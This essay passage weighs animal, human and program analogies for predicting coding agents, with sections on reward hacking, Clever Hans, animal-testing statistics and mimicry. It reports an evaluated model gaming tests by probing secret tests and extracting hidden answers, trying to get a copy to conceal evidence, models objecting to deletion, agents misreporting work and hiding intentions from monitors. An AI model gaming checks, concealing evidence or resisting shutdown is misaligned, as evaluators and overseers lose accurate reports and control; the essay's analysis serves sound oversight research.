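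The expression also suggests when reward hacking will start and how hard it will be to stop. An agent that never tries cheating in training can't learn it this way, because c is zero. Once the agent sometimes cheats, the habit can grow quickly, because the push towards cheating is about 25 times as strong when it cheats half the time as when it cheats 1% of the time. Catching some of the cheating may not be enough to stop it. If a monitor catches a share q of the attempts and scores those as 0, R_C falls to 1 − q. On tasks where honest work passes 20% of the time, cheating still earns more reward on average than honest work until the monitor catches 80% of it. Until then, training also favours the kinds of cheating that the monitor misses.

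Real training offers more than two options and often mixes several scores, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the pressure. Trainers can also reward a response to the wrong signal. In Scientific American's *How Understanding Animals Can Help Us Maximize Artificial Intelligence*, a former animal trainer imagines an oven buzzer that goes off every time she tells her dog to sit. The dog comes to treat the buzzer as a command too. Similarly, an agent whose developers punished cheating only in tasks with a certain layout might learn to be honest when it sees that layout.

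### GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's tests

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found extensive reward hacking when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR's June 2026 report counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating (METR, 2026). By this definition, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

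The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate lies beyond the tasks' reliable range |

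Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares measuring the model to using a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when the user is barefoot and over 3,000 pounds when the user wears boots. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

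Someone who pictured a trained animal would expect this, since the model went after the score. But it is not a clean test of the comparison, because METR did not vary what the training rewarded, and a student who cared only about marks might behave similarly. A better test would train copies of one model with different scoring rules and compare how they cheat.

METR also found something reassuring in the result. The model's bad habits were fairly easy to see, which suggests that OpenAI would probably notice worse ones. METR gives some of the credit to OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. Someone who has scolded a dog only when she caught it stealing will recognise the worry. The dog may learn to steal when the room is empty. METR therefore says that it could become more concerned if future models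 showed far fewer bad habits, and OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy to conceal evidence. (OpenAI's staff had to approve the report, though METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

### Where the trained animal stops helping

A manager can explain to an agent what she wants, which a trainer can't do with a dog. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, and stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating sharply in *ImpossibleBench*. Instructions differ from cues like "sit" because a dog learns each cue over many repetitions, whereas an agent can often follow a sentence that nobody has written before. A forecaster who looks only at past rewards will therefore miss how new instructions can change an agent's behavior.

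Skinner's method also depended on hunger. Experimenters withheld food for a few hours beforehand, and a rat stopped pressing the lever once it had eaten enough. An agent's reward is only a number. The agent need not want it and can't be sated by it.

The comparison is also misleading about what happens after training. A dog gradually gives up a trick that no longer earns treats, but a deployed network does not learn from its tasks. An agent that cheats will therefore keep cheating without any reward until its developers retrain it or someone changes its instructions or scaffold. If a manager scolds it, any effect will end with the conversation unless the scaffold saves the scolding.

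Animals also bring instincts to their training. Keller and Marian Breland, who had studied with Skinner, taught raccoons to put coins in a box, but the raccoons began rubbing the coins together as if washing food. An agent brings habits from pre-training instead of instincts. One is the tendency to produce likely text, which made GPT-4 decode messages incorrectly. These habits come from human writing, which is one reason some researchers prefer to call language models ghosts rather than animals.

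### Clever Hans and the simpler explanation

People who study animals have often found simple explanations for impressive performances. In 1904 a German horse called Hans became famous for answering questions about arithmetic, clocks and playing cards by tapping his hoof. Some observers suspected his trainer of giving signals, but Hans could perform when the trainer was away, and an official inquiry declared his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions one at a time. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the questioner's face was hidden from him. He had learned to stop tapping when the questioner's expression changed slightly. Questioners made these changes unknowingly, and Pfungst could not suppress his own even when he tried.

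In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that researchers should not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough to explain what it did. Morgan's terrier, for example, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had watched the dog discover this by chance and slowly improve, so insight was not needed to explain it. He later added that the higher explanation is acceptable if there is independent evidence that the animal has the faculty.

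GPT-5.6 Sol came close to repeating Hans's performance when it extracted the expected answer from hidden source code. Anyone who saw only the final submission would have credited it with solving the task. But Morgan's canon requires a scale from lower to higher faculties, and the scale for animals does not suit agents very well. Reading a face is simpler than arithmetic for a horse, but writing code that exposes a secret test could easily take an agent more skill than the task itself. It seems more useful to list the ways an agent could have produced a result, and then choose conditions in which those ways would lead to different results.

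In her 2025 NeurIPS keynote, *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, Melanie Mitchell called for testing AI systems with methods from research on animals and infants. Her essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* sets out six principles from that research, including control experiments, variations on each test, and close study of errors. Her group applied them to puzzles in which the solver sees how a few coloured grids change and has to change another grid by the same rule. They asked o3, Claude and Gemini to state the rule as well as give the answer. Among correct answers, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models.

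The models received each colour as a number, which people never saw, and some of the models' other rules relied on these numbers. In a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, for example, Gemini's rule used properties of the numbers. The controls also showed that a score can underestimate a model. When the models received the puzzles as pictures, they sometimes stated the right rule but got the grid wrong because they had misjudged its size.

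One control experiment rarely settles a question. In 2007 researchers reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another climb a hill over one that pushed it down. A second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helpful scene, and in its own experiments infants preferred whichever puppet was paired with the bouncing. The first group's lead author disputed this in 2015. In 2024 a study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell complains that such exchanges are rare in AI, where reviewers tend to dismiss repeat experiments as incremental.

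### An arena for agents and children

The arena that housed the virtual Skinner chamber was first built to give artificial agents the tests that researchers give to animals. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced it because agents trained by reinforcement learning could reach superhuman scores on one problem and then fail to generalise. The agent is a ball in a walled square. It gains points by touching green or yellow balls, and loses them by touching red ones or taking too long. The 900 tasks (three versions each of 300 designs) fall into ten levels, from fetching food in the open to using objects as tools. In one task, a reward rolls out of sight behind a wall, and the agent has to work out where it went. More than 60 teams entered a 2019 competition on the tasks, which they had not seen beforehand.

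*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 of the competition's agents on 40 of the tasks. The median child earned 63% of the available points and the median agent 35%. The two groups did about equally well on the two easiest levels, and the children did much better on the rest, although tool use was hard for both. Testing the children was worthwhile because adults often overestimate what children can do. For instance, children do not reliably think of bending a wire into a hook until they are 8 to 10.

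The agents' errors suggested that they relied on shortcuts. They did much worse on a simple food-fetching task when the walls and floor had unusual colours, even though the colours didn't affect where the food was. The comparison with children wasn't entirely even, because the children had twice as long for each task to allow for slower reactions, but the extra time doesn't explain why colour affected the agents' performance.

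Two years later, *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested language models in the same arena. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro received a picture of the scene and wrote short scripts to turn or move. They passed some tasks on the two easiest levels and very few on the harder ones, and the children outperformed them. Adding an example of expert play to the instructions made no notable difference overall.

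It is hard to tell what the models lacked. They received a new picture only when a script had finished, so a model that turned all the way around within one script could miss a reward at its side. They also often stopped slightly to one side of the reward and had to turn back, and they could use only 30 scripts per task. A model might have correctly inferred that the ball was behind the wall and still failed to steer to it. The models also date from 2024, so their scores are not a good guide to current agents.

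Training on the tasks themselves didn't ensure success either. In the 2025 study, an agent trained with PPO on a version of every task would have come 61st out of 64 in the competition, one place below an agent that moved at random. Yet the two best entries in 2019 used customised forms of PPO with their own training programmes. The name of the learning method is therefore a poor predictor of how well an agent will do.

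No animals took part in these comparisons. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues could compare the agents with animals only indirectly, using results from physical versions of the tasks. They hoped that animals would later do the virtual tasks using a joystick or touchscreen.

### Borrowing the method without the likeness

Researchers can test agents with experiments designed for animals without assuming that agents resemble animals. Pfungst's controls worked because they separated two explanations of the horse's tapping, that it was calculating or that it was responding to its questioner's cues, and they would have worked equally well on a mechanical horse. Researchers assume a likeness only when they extend a result from animals to agents, for example by expecting an agent that finds hidden objects to have the other abilities of an ape that finds them. That inference is much weaker for agents,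 because they share no ancestors with apes.

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, make a similar distinction about the methods of human psychology. They argue that an agent can be measured, for example on how well its confidence matches its accuracy and how easily a user's false claim sways it, without being a psychological subject as a human is. They warn against inferring a human-like inner life from fluent behaviour, and equally against ignoring stable patterns of behaviour because the system is artificial. Their full profile of an agent is still a proposal, but a manager could ask their questions without settling what the agent is.

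She could begin by running her 100 impossible tasks and a matching set of possible ones, both with the tests visible and with them hidden. If her agent passes fewer of the possible tasks when the tests are hidden, it may have been using the tests to cheat, or it may have been using them honestly to find its own mistakes. *ImpossibleBench* suggests the second explanation, because hiding the tests also hurt honest work there. To find out which is right, she could leave the tests visible while the agent works and then check the finished code against new tests it has never seen, since code that only appears to work should fail them.

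### The working animal

Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, argues in *The New Breed* (2021) that animals are a better model for robots than humans are. People have worked for thousands of years with animals that sense, decide and act for themselves, and chose them largely because their abilities differ from human ones. Oxen pulled ploughs and pigeons carried messages. Darling's argument is about how people should use robots and who should be responsible for them. She does not claim that robots work like animals internally.

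People who think of a robot as an artificial human expect it to take over a person's job, whereas those who think of it as a working animal expect it to do the parts of the job that suit it while people reorganise the rest. For example, a good sheepdog lets a shepherd look after more sheep but doesn't replace the shepherd.

People who compare a robot with a human may ask whether the robot itself is to blame. Medieval European courts did sometimes put animals on trial, but hardly anyone would seek justice that way now. When an animal causes harm, blame falls on the people who own, train or handle it, and often depends on what they knew. In the Book of Exodus, the owner of an ox that kills someone is guilty if he had been warned that it gored people and failed to keep it in. METR has published a warning about cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, so by that standard, a company that gives it an important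 task without checking its work could hardly claim to be surprised if it cheated.

LawAI likewise associates the animal comparison with systems that have some autonomy but lack full human competence. The comparison raises questions of liability, especially in war. International lawyers have compared autonomous weapons with ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animal combatants, and the choice affects whether the weapons are legal. Some writers also use the animal comparison to argue for rules against abusing robots, either for the robots' sake or because cruelty to them might make people more callous toward one another.

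Comparing an agent with a simple animal can also lower people's expectations of it. The former trainer in Scientific American suggests telling Tesla owners that their car's autopilot is mentally equivalent to a worm, so that they keep their hands on the wheel. This is sensible for drivers, but the comparison would be a bad way to describe a coding agent. The trainer, writing about an earlier generation of AI, says that such systems cannot understand concepts, and a manager who believed this would not expect her agent to find the answer key.

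An obvious objection to comparing agents with working animals is that no animal talks, writes code or can be copied. A sheepdog can't wrongly tell the shepherd that all the sheep are in, but an agent can misreport what it has done, so the person responsible for it has to check its reports as well as its work. The forecast about labour is also weaker for agents that write code. Oxen and pigeons did things that people do badly, whereas a coding agent does much of what a programmer does, and it may replace some programmers as well as help others. Darling's case is stronger for robots that lift and carry than for agents that do office work.

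Copying makes it harder to decide who is responsible. If one dog bites someone, it makes sense to ask how its owner kept it. If ten thousand companies run the same network and it deletes files at all of them, the care each company took probably explains little of the damage. A better comparison for the developer is a manufacturer that sold ten thousand cars with the same faulty brake.

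## Checking what a biological comparison rests on

A manager who predicts what her coding agent will do by comparing it to an employee or a dog is using a kind of inference that people have practised mostly on living things. It often works for living things, for reasons biologists can explain. Few of those reasons apply to artificial agents, so the same similarity can deserve much less weight when one of the things compared is a machine.

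### Why one living thing helps to predict another

The philosopher John Norton holds that no general rule makes analogies work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in his view, each sound analogy depends on particular facts about the target, which he calls the fact of analogy. A match in logical form can't replace those facts. Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as" has the same logical form among swans as "has the same length as" has among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect line segments of the same length to do so.

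Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, has proposed a two-part test. Within the source, there must be a clear connection between the known similarities and the feature someone wants to carry over, and there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target. Hesse required the connection to be causal, but Bartha doesn't, so Franklin's argument about lightning can pass his test.

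Between living things, the connection usually comes from common descent. A human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper contain the same main bones because humans, bats and whales inherited them from a common ancestor. Biologists call this a homology. Related species inherit genes, and with them the way embryos build organs and much of their cell chemistry, so they share whole sets of traits. Someone who sees an unfamiliar animal suckling its young can predict that it has hair, a four-chambered heart and three small bones in each middle ear.

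Unrelated species can also come to resemble each other because they faced similar problems. Bats and birds evolved wings separately, and box jellyfish have eyes with lenses, as humans do. Such convergence supports a narrower inference than shared descent does. A lens suggests that an animal uses images in some way, but it doesn't show that the animal has a brain like ours, since box jellyfish have no central brain.

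### How well animals predict people

Drug companies test compounds on animals before giving them to people, and their records show how far we can rely on a likeness between species. In 2000 Olson and colleagues published a survey of 150 compounds that had caused 221 toxic effects in people. According to *Animal to human translation*, a review from 2019, tests on rodents and other animals together had predicted 71% of these effects, and tests on rodents alone had predicted 43%.

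The survey covered only compounds that had harmed people, so it can't show how often animals react badly to a drug that people tolerate. *Are animal models predictive for humans?*, a 2009 critique, disputes how defenders of animal testing have used the survey. A fuller method is to treat the animal test like any medical test and calculate its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a sign is when the trait is present than when it is absent. Bailey, Thew and Balls, who all worked for organisations that want to end or replace animal experiments, did this in *An Analysis of the Use of Dogs in Predicting Human Toxicology*.

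The IQ Consortium, an industry group, published figures for 182 drugs that allow this calculation. *Six decades of evidence* reports that animals had shown 48% of the toxic effects that people later suffered, and had shown no effect in 84% of the cases where people suffered none. A toxic effect in animals was therefore three times as likely when people would also suffer it (48% against 16%). The 2019 review also reports that 161 of the 287 drug ingredients researchers had tested in rodents caused cancer in the animals. Its figures for cancer give a ratio of only about 1.4.

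| | Chance of harm in people before the animal test | After a positive test | After a negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic effects, 182 drugs | about 20% | 43% | 14% |
| Cancer, 287 ingredients | about 16% | 20% | 10% |

The first column is calculated from the published figures and affects how the others should be read. *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* takes the IQ result to mean that a clean animal test strongly predicts safety in people, since 86% of clean tests were right. But about 80% of all cases were harmless, so a clean test raised the probability of safety by only about six percentage points.

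How well the inference works also depends on the trait. Olson and colleagues found agreement above 80% for effects on the blood, gut and heart but below 35% for effects on the skin. A later Japanese study found less than 30% for the heart. According to the National Academies, rats and humans absorb drugs through the gut at similar rates, but the share of a swallowed dose that reaches the bloodstream correlates at only 0.55 between the two species, because their guts and livers break drugs down differently. *Pre-clinical animal models are poor predictors of human toxicities* concludes that animal tests did not accurately predict harm in early trials of 108 cancer drugs, though those trials were small enough to miss some of it.

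All these figures leave out the many compounds that companies drop after animal tests, because nobody learns what those would have done to people. The figures also concern difficult questions, not ones that can be answered without a study, such as whether a rat has a liver. Still, a rat and a person have an ancestor, cells and organs in common, and the ratio for a specific toxic effect is about 3. A person and a coding agent have none of these in common, so it would be surprising if comparing them generally gave a higher ratio.

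### Shared behaviour with a different cause

Common descent is strong evidence that two species share a mechanism, but people can still misidentify that mechanism. Daniel Povinelli, Jesse Bering and Steve Giambrone made this point in a 2000 paper, which Language Log's *Povinelli et al. on "Reinterpretation"* quotes at length. They criticised the old argument that if a mental state causes some behaviour in me, an animal that behaves the same way probably has that state too. For example, a person who deceives a rival usually thinks about what the rival believes, so by this argument a chimpanzee that deceives a rival probably does too.

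Povinelli and colleagues propose that deception, grudges and reconciliation evolved in primates long before humans could think about anyone's beliefs. On their account, humans kept these behaviours and later learned to describe them in terms of beliefs and intentions. Apes and people may well behave this way from the same cause, but that cause is older than the one a person would give. How much apes understand about one another's minds remains in dispute, but the warning against relying on people's own explanations applies either way.

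A comparison with a human can fail because of a mistake about the human. The manager may think that she reports faulty tests because she understands what they are for. If she does it from habit, or because a colleague once got into trouble, she will look for the wrong thing in her agent.

### What an agent does not share with an animal

An artificial agent shares no ancestor with any animal, doesn't develop from an embryo, and has no metabolism. It may also learn differently. Developers train networks by backpropagation, which works backward from an error to calculate how to adjust each number in the network. Babic and Wilson (2026), in *The Problem of Other AI Minds*, say that nothing in the brain resembles this. Čevora (2019), in *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, is less certain, because parts of the brain have feedback connections that could carry errors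 backward, but he says nobody had convincingly shown that they do. Since researchers have looked for this similarity and not found it, a forecaster shouldn't rely on it.

The agent also lacks the drives that explain much of what animals do. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an organism depends on an uncertain supply of resources, so a situation can be good or bad for its survival. A prompt doesn't supply a language model with resources it needs or threaten its survival. Animals avoid danger, but this is therefore little reason to expect an agent to avoid being switched off.

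An agent might still resist, but for other reasons. Short dialogues about what "I" means changed how often the models Hao and Ho tested objected to being deleted, whereas redefining a word would not change a mouse's fear of death. If an agent's resistance comes from its training text or instructions, it will occur under different conditions from an animal's, and predictions based on animals will be wrong about when to expect it.

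Skills that usually go together in people can also occur separately in a network, as in the models that could do advanced mathematics but misjudged whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. A network can learn each skill somewhat separately, depending on what its training text and scores contained. The manager can't infer from her agent's skill with databases that it will handle dates correctly, though she could reasonably infer this about most programmers.

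### Signs learned by imitation

The most serious difference concerns the evidence. John Stuart Mill argued that other people have feelings because their bodies and behaviour resemble his, and he knew that feelings caused his own behaviour. Babic and Wilson point out that this argument would fail if Mill had good reason to think a hidden puppeteer was moving the other bodies, because behaviour that looked the same would have a different cause.

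They and the other philosophers in this debate are asking whether AI systems are conscious, but the form of their arguments applies to any trait people infer from an outward sign, including a coding agent's honesty. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) describe that form most exactly in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. They define mimicry as involving a model, a mimic and a receiver. The model has a visible feature that normally indicates another feature. The mimic has a similar visible feature because of how a receiver will respond to the resemblance.

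Viceroy butterflies, for example, resemble monarch butterflies, which are toxic. A bird that has learned to avoid monarchs also avoids viceroys, which explains why viceroys evolved the pattern. A viceroy's pattern is therefore not evidence that it is toxic. It might still be toxic, at least to some predators, but a naturalist would need other evidence. A cloud that looks like a dog is not a mimic, because nobody's reaction to it explains why it has that shape.

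Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that language models fit this definition, because pre-training rewards only a match with human text, and developers want that match for the sake of people who will read the output. If the training texts had been different and the world the same, the model would have answered differently. They contrast the model with a child who repeats a new word on seeing the object it names. The child is also imitating, but says the word because she knows what it refers to. In post-training, developers also reward correct answers and successful actions, so the finished model is no longer a pure mimic. Schwitzgebel and Pober conclude only that the usual inference from sign to trait has lost its support, so anyone who still wants to draw it needs a further argument.

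Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch had described a closely related difficulty, which they call the gaming problem, in a 2023 Aeon essay reproduced by York University's news site YFile (2023). In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine published conversations in which the company's language model LaMDA wrote that it feared being turned off. From a person, such words would be evidence of fear. But LaMDA's training text contained countless descriptions of fear that people had found believable, so it could have produced the words whether or not it felt fear, and without any intention to deceive. The problem extends beyond words. Researchers in London have built a robot patient that grimaces when a trainee doctor presses too hard, using only a pressure sensor and a stored set of expressions.

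In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Birch says nobody has to worry whether a mouse knows what humans find persuasive. An octopus or a crab that tends its wounds and gives up good shelter to avoid a shock hasn't read about the signs of sentience that researchers look for. For that reason, Andrews and Birch think a long and varied list of signs is good evidence of sentience in an animal. A language model may show the same signs only because descriptions of them were in its training text.

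Developers can also directly train a model to show a sign of knowledge, such as brevity. Babic and Wilson mention a "yap score" that kept OpenAI's o3 from writing too much, because people distrusted models that went on at length. A programmer may answer briefly because she knows the answer, but a brief answer from a model trained to be brief is weaker evidence that the model knows it.

Predictions about behavior are easier to check than claims about consciousness, however. Nobody can observe another being's feelings, but the manager can give her agent faulty tests and watch what it does. If it imitated an honest programmer in everything, including the work nobody checks, it would be honest for her purposes. Imitation misleads her when a sign of honesty is easier to copy than honesty itself. An agent loses nothing by writing a paragraph about the importance of tests, but reporting a faulty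 test may mean giving up a passing score. Schwitzgebel and Pober similarly argue that, over evolutionary time, the obvious way for a creature to behave reliably as though it had a long-term memory is to have one.

### The effect in numbers

Suppose the manager gives a probability of 0.3 to the hypothesis that her agent reliably reports faulty tests. Before it starts work, the agent explains, without being asked, why nobody should tamper with them. All the figures in this example are invented. Among programmers, let 80% of the reliable ones say something like this and 10% of the others, which makes the likelihood ratio 8. If the same figures held for agents, her new probability would be

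0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77.

Now suppose that agents have learned from human text, and from the scores people gave them, that such remarks go down well. Reliable agents still make them 80% of the time, but unreliable ones now do so 60% of the time. The ratio falls to 1.33, and the result is

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.66 ≈ 0.36.

The agent has said the same thing in both cases. The sign is as common among reliable agents as before, so someone who thinks only about reliable agents will not notice that anything has changed. The rodent tests for cancer also had a low ratio, about 1.4, for a similar reason. More than half of the ingredients caused cancer in rodents, including most of those that seem not to cause it in people.

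More signs of the same kind may not help. Five independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, would raise the probability from 0.3 to 0.64. But if one habit of writing like a conscientious colleague produces all five, the last four add almost nothing. Politeness, apologies and a careful summary of the work could easily all come from that habit.

To estimate the figure that matters, the manager could take agents that have already got around faulty tests and count how many make the speech about tests. If most do, she should ignore the speech.

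### Text and shared problems as common causes

People wrote the text that shaped a language model's weights, so human minds are among the causes of what it does, a link with people that an octopus lacks. The persona selection model relies on this link. A language model can even learn groups of traits from the text, because the characters people write about have traits that go together. This may be why training GPT-4o on insecure code also changed its behavior outside coding.

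However, these bundles reflect what people have written, not how people are built. People often complain in writing about being tired, so an agent may write that it needs a break even though its network doesn't tire. Later training can also make an expectation based on text less reliable by rewarding or punishing the behaviour.

Imitation may also have produced a similar mechanism along with the similar behaviour. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) suggests that researchers might find mechanisms behind an AI agent's mimicry that do the same job as those in a human brain. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept this possibility. In the same way, a butterfly might come to copy the monarch's colours by making the monarch's poison. But someone has to look inside the network to find out, because a fluent answer can't show what mechanism produced it.

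Another reply is that networks and brains might converge on similar solutions to similar problems, as bats and birds did with wings. Čevora describes some evidence for this. In early experiments, David Rumelhart and Jay McClelland found that simple networks guessed the hidden parts of partly covered words much as people do. Later researchers compared deep networks with human brains as both processed the same images, and found that both built up from simple patterns to more complex ones.

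Čevora, a data scientist, is not impressed by these results because he thinks the likeness comes from engineers' decisions to build networks in layers and to scan an image with the same small filter throughout. Daniel Yamins and colleagues partly answered this objection in 2014. They compared many layered networks with recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, and the networks that recognised objects better also tended to predict the neurons' responses better. All the networks were layered, so layering alone can't explain this difference, and the task of recognising objects seems to have contributed to the likeness.

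This supports comparing brain and network on the early steps of seeing, where they have nearly the same job, but not on boredom or loyalty, which play no part in recognising a chair. Even in vision, their solutions may be similar only up to a point. The agents in the Animal-AI competition could find food in an arena but did much worse when the walls changed colour.

### Whether organisms and machines differ in kind

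The differences so far have been facts about particular systems, and some biologists think there is no deeper difference behind them. Bongard and Levin (2021), in *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines*, argue that people who contrast organisms with machines have old machines in mind. Engineers now evolve robots and jet engines in software by generating random designs, scoring them, and replacing the worst with altered copies of the best, which weakens the usual contrast between designed machines and evolved organisms. Other researchers join living tissue to electronics, and the result is hard to classify as either organism or machine.

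Bongard and Levin do accept some differences between organisms and machines "for now". An organism has competent parts at every level. Its cells and tissues pursue their own goals and can make up for damage. Engineers rarely build machines this way, but Bongard and Levin expect them to start and see no reason in principle why they couldn't.

They make a good case that no sharp line separates organisms from machines, but a forecaster also needs to know whether the systems being compared share a cause for the trait in question. A dog and a coding agent may lie on a continuum of possible systems and still share no such cause. The best examples they give do involve a shared cause. Evolved machines, like organisms, tend to be inefficient and full of parts with overlapping functions, because both kinds of evolution copy and modify what is already there. Trained and evolved robots also often achieve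 the requested result in unexpected ways, as agents do when they get around tests. In each case the likeness comes from a similar process, and someone could have predicted it from that process without asking whether robots are alive.

The biologist Johannes Jaeger takes the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), which names three fundamental differences between organisms and algorithms. First, an organism makes and maintains its own body, which gives it a goal that nobody assigned, to stay alive. Second, an organism's physical and symbolic sides are inseparable, while engineers keep software as independent of hardware as they can. Third, an organism lives in a "large world", where information is scarce and ambiguous and it must first work out what the problem is, while an algorithm operates in a small world of well-defined data. Jaeger concludes that an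 algorithm always acts on behalf of someone else and that people should stop calling such systems agents.

Some of Jaeger's account fits working agents. A coding agent doesn't maintain itself, and someone has to start it. But Jaeger also held that algorithms can't deal with ambiguous problems, and people now give agents ambiguous requests every day, often with useful results. More importantly, his account doesn't imply that an agent will keep to what its user wanted, because an agent whose goals come from outside can still behave in ways no person intended. When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted an answer from hidden source code, the aim of scoring well may have come entirely from OpenAI's training and METR's task, as Jaeger would say, but the method still surprised people.

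### Ghosts and animals

Two AI researchers disagreed about much the same question in 2025. In September, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that language models are a dead end because they learn to imitate what people say and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. Animals do, and he thought that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

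Andrej Karpathy, who had worked at OpenAI and Tesla, replied in October with an essay that called language models ghosts, meaning that they are a kind of statistical distillation of human documents with some further training on top. He also thought Sutton had overlooked how much animals know at birth. A newborn zebra can run within hours, which is too soon for it to have learned by trial and error. Evolution prepared it to run, and pre-training on text is a rough practical substitute for what evolution does.

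Sutton and Karpathy agree about how language models learn, and disagree mainly about whether to build on that kind of learning. Forecasters will learn more by comparing what "animal" and "ghost" imply. Sutton's animal would learn on the job, so a manager could correct it one day and expect better work the next. Karpathy's ghost would start with a great deal of human knowledge but forget the correction unless the scaffold saved it. Present coding agents are like the ghost in that they forget corrections the scaffold doesn't save.

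They are not pure ghosts, because training by score has become a growing part of their development. Karpathy allowed that further training might make them more like animals. This would change what their behaviour is evidence of. Schwitzgebel and Pober say that the mimicry argument would no longer apply to a system that learned mainly by dealing with the world directly and being rewarded for practical success. If such an agent asked for help, nobody could explain the request by saying that people ask for help in books. The agent might also be harder to predict from human text, for the same reason.

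### Human evolution as a precedent

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, use evolution as a precedent for AI training. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they point out that natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more of their genes. But it gave people a taste for sugar and fat, among many other things, rather than an overriding desire to pass on their genes. People now eat ice cream, drink calorie-free sweeteners and use contraception. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that developers who train an AI toward one goal will get a system that wants something else, which nobody will be able to predict.

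Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, had already criticized this comparison in essays from 2022 and 2023. He argues that modern people learn from birth in the modern world, rather than being trained in an ancient environment and then moved to a new one. A child's brain rewards her as she eats ice cream. In machine learning terms, she is a new training run with different rewards from an ancient hunter's. Her taste for ice cream is therefore weak evidence of how a system that has finished training will behave in new conditions.

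Pope also says that evolution had much cruder tools than developers have. It could act only on genes, which set up a brain's learning and its rewards, and it never scored a person's individual choices. Developers score a model's outputs directly, and they do so very many times. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers score outputs, not motives, and that many different motives can lead to the same outputs during training.

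The comparison seems sound for a modest claim. Evolution and training both select by results, and such a process can produce behaviour that achieves the measured results in ways no designer would want. Reward hacking shows this directly in agents, so the claim doesn't need evolutionary evidence. The larger claim, that an advanced system's goals will end up as far from its training as contraception is from passing on genes, would require evolution and training to have much more in common, and Pope has identified differences between them that bear on this. Human evolution is also a single case, so it can show that such a result is possible but not how often to expect it.

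### A checklist

Before she carries an expectation over from a living thing to her agent, the manager can ask two questions.

1. What common cause would produce this trait in both?
2. Would the sign that I am relying on appear even without that cause?

The first question applies Bartha's and Norton's tests to one trait at a time, and the answer to the second is the likelihood ratio. Below are the results for some expectations about a coding agent.

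| Expectation | Possible common cause | Would the sign appear anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| It will exploit a weak test, as a dog exploits a careless trainer | Learning from rewards | Less likely, if it exploited tests it had never seen |
| It will respond to a firm instruction, as an employee would | Human text about following orders, and training to follow them | Yes, if the sign is a promise to comply; no, if it is a change in what the agent does |
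| Its work will suffer after eight hours because it is tired | None | Yes, since people often write that they are tired |
| It will resist replacement, as an animal resists death | No survival drive, though text and training may produce something similar | Yes, if the sign is a statement that it is afraid |

Tired people and artificial agents have no obvious common cause of decline, so the manager should drop the comparison and predict any decline in the agent's performance from how the system works.

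People who find that no familiar comparison fits sometimes call AI systems alien. The word is a useful warning against careless comparisons, but it predicts nothing, because it removes expectations based on humans or animals without replacing them. Calling a system alien gives no more reason to expect deception than to expect indifference to what happens. An actual alien might be easier to interpret in one respect. Schwitzgebel and Pober would by default take an alien's greeting at face value if it greeted someone on leaving its spaceship, because the alien would have evolved its behaviour without copying ours. The coding agent learned its greetings from people, so the manager has to find out by other means whether it will report the faulty test.

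## Testing and scoring the comparisons against behaviour

The manager can find out how far to trust each comparison by using it to predict what her agent will do and then watching the agent. She needs little more than a spreadsheet, but she has to enter the predictions before she looks at the agent's behaviour. She can then use Bayes' rule to update her trust in each comparison, treating the comparisons as hypotheses.

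### The procedure

1. She lists events that may soon happen, all about the same agent and the same kind of question.
2. For each event she writes down the probability she would give it if she had only the program comparison to go on. She does the same for the human and the animal, and adds a sentence of reasoning each time.
3. She keeps the events on which the three numbers differ and drops the rest.
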